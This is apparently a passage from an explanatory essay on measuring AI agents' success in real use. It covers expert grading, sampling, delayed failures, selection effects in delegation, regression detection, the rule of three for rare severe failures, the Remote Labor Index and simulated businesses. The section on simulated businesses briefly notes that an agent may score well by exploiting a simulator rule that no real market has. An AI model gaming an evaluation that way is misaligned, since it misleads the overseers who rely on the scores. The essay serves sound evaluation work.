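An evaluator can also grade what the agent does for its users instead of adjusting a suite's score. OpenAI has tried to measure this among its own staff, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that its agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about why, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Possible reasons in METR's note include that suite tasks have clear goals and need little background knowledge, and that developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade.

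The basic method is to record every episode (one request and everything the agent does in response) and have experts grade a random sample. If an agent handles 20,000 episodes a month and experts judge 150 of a sample of 200 successful, the estimated success rate is 75%, with a Wilson interval of 69% to 80%. User ratings are much cheaper, but they come only from users who choose to leave them, and users may miss mistakes that an expert would notice.

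Important but uncommon requests may need a larger share of the sample. If 5% of episodes involve payments, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten. The evaluator could instead grade 100 payment episodes and 100 others. If 60% of the payment episodes and 90% of the others succeed, the overall rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90%, or 88.5%. Pooling the 200 grades would give 75%, because payments make up half the sample but only 5% of all episodes.

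### Abandoned tasks and late failures

Users often leave without saying whether they got what they wanted. Suppose 600 of 1,000 episodes succeed, 150 fail and users abandon 250. Some of those users may have left because they had what they needed. As with ungraded trials, the true success rate could be from 60%, if none of them did, to 85%, if all of them did. Grading a random sample of the abandoned episodes narrows this range. If 30% of the sample met the user's need, the estimated rate would be (600 + 0.3 × 250) / 1,000, or 67.5%.

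Other failures appear only later. A program may run for a month before a bug brings it down, and a customer may dispute a refund weeks after the conversation. This makes recent episodes look better than old ones, because their failures have had less time to appear. The remedy is to choose a follow-up period, such as 30 days, and count only the failures that appear within it. An episode from last week should be left out until its 30 days are over, even if it has already failed. Otherwise, early failures would be counted before the successes from the same week.

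### Users choose what to delegate

A success rate from real use describes the tasks that people chose to give the agent. They may hand over only what they expect it to manage, which makes the rate higher than it would be for all of their work. As they gain confidence they may delegate harder tasks, and the rate can then fall while the agent improves:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Share that are hard | Overall rate |
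|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80% | 20% | 20% | 68% |
| This year | 90% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

The agent in this made-up example has improved on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate is 3 points lower because a larger share of its tasks are now the harder kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes such a shift in practice, with researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks and agents succeeding at them more often.

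Reporting the rate separately for each kind and length of task removes part of the problem. Weighting this year's rates by last year's mix of tasks would give 80%. But users may still pick the easier tasks within each category. To measure how well the agent does on work that people now keep for themselves, a company could list its upcoming tasks and assign some to the agent at random. This is practical only where a failure would do little harm.

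### Changes after an update

An update to the model, its instructions or its tools can suddenly change the success rate. The evaluator should therefore record the versions used in each episode, to avoid averaging results from two different agents.

Random sampling is a slow way to notice a small decline. If experts grade 200 episodes before an update and 200 after it, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true drop of that size with 80% power would take about 1,250 graded episodes for each version.

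A fixed suite is better for this purpose because both versions can attempt the same tasks, and comparing their results task by task removes much of the noise. The company could run the suite before each release and check samples of real work for problems the suite does not cover. If the score on the suite is steady but the success rate in real use falls, the requests or the environment may have changed.

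### When no severe failure has occurred

A sample may contain no severe failures at all, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong person. This does not show that the agent never causes them. If a severe failure occurs with probability q in each independent episode, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance is only 5%:

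(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of severe failures could still be as high as about 1% after 300 episodes without one. At 20,000 episodes a month, that would mean about 200 severe failures a month. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 episodes without a severe failure. METR's figure of about 300 tasks for a 99% horizon is roughly consistent with this rule.

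The rule fails if the episodes are not independent. If 300 episodes come from 30 customers, and each customer's episodes nearly always turn out alike, the evidence is closer to that of 30 independent episodes and the limit is about 10%. The rule also assumes that graders recognise every severe failure. If they would miss half of them, the limit for 300 episodes doubles to 2%. Counting episodes from before an update to the agent towards the 300 assumes that the update did not add a new way to fail.

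A single severe failure in 300 episodes raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Developers who repair the cause should not drop that episode and claim a limit of 1% again, because the repaired agent has to be tested on a new sample.

### Paid projects and expert judgement

The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators instead of automatic tests. They compare the agent's result on each project with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 freelance projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of work, an average of over 25 hours each.

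The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that these three models also had stronger scaffolds, so better models may not explain the whole rise. On 7 September the leaderboard's top score was 15.8% (Yanakiev, 2026), with a Wilson interval of about 12% to 21%. It was lower than the top score in July by less than one project out of 240.

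The index sets a more meaningful standard than an ordinary pass rate because a client had already paid for each job. Evaluators can also notice flaws that nobody wrote a test for, such as a clumsy design or an unusable drawing. However, grading is slow and depends on taste, and success is harder when the professional did outstanding work. The index also tests agents working alone, but Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, found that adding a human expert raised agents' completion rates by up to 70%, according to Yanakiev.

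A suite built from real commissions still differs from a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed the index and two similar suites, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to accompany greater practical usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, they argue that even high scores would not show that an agent could do a whole job.

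Experts can judge work that has no reference solution. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff did not consider any of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". The newer models can finish programming tasks that take a person days, so a high pass rate on checkable work is weak evidence of good judgement. Experts may disagree about what counts as useful, so at least two should score each result independently.

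### Simulated businesses

A long simulation can test whether an agent copes with the consequences of its own decisions. In the simulated supply chain of *MANGO Arena*, an agent that orders too much stock has to deal with the surplus later. The evaluator doesn't need a list of tasks and can measure the outcome by profit or by whether the company survives.

The estimate is less precise because hundreds of linked decisions produce only one independent result. Suppose five one-year runs end with profits of $90,000, $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000 and a loss of $300,000. The average profit is $24,000, which is not close to the result of any run. Publishing all five results would show four good years and one disastrous one, but five runs are far too few to estimate how often such failures happen. Profit also depends on the simulator's rules and on the other companies in it, and an agent may do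 well by exploiting a rule that no real market has.

### Studying a few real tasks closely

An evaluator can also watch people use an agent on a small number of real tasks. According to METR's January note, turning a time horizon into an estimate of time saved would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. Evaluators could measure these times from screen recordings or detailed logs.

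Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the person spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 15 minutes checking the result, then does the whole task by hand in the 40% of cases where the agent fails. The average time is 25 + 0.4 × 60 = 49 minutes, which saves 11 minutes. If checking took 30 minutes, the average would be 64 minutes, so using the agent would take longer than working by hand, even with the same 60% success rate.

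Close study of a few tasks can reveal such drawbacks and show why an agent fails on work unlike anything in a benchmark suite, but the sample is too small to give a precise success rate. If an agent succeeds on eight of ten tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, even if the tasks are a random sample. Usually they are not, because people who agree to have their work recorded may be unusually keen on the agent or good at using it.
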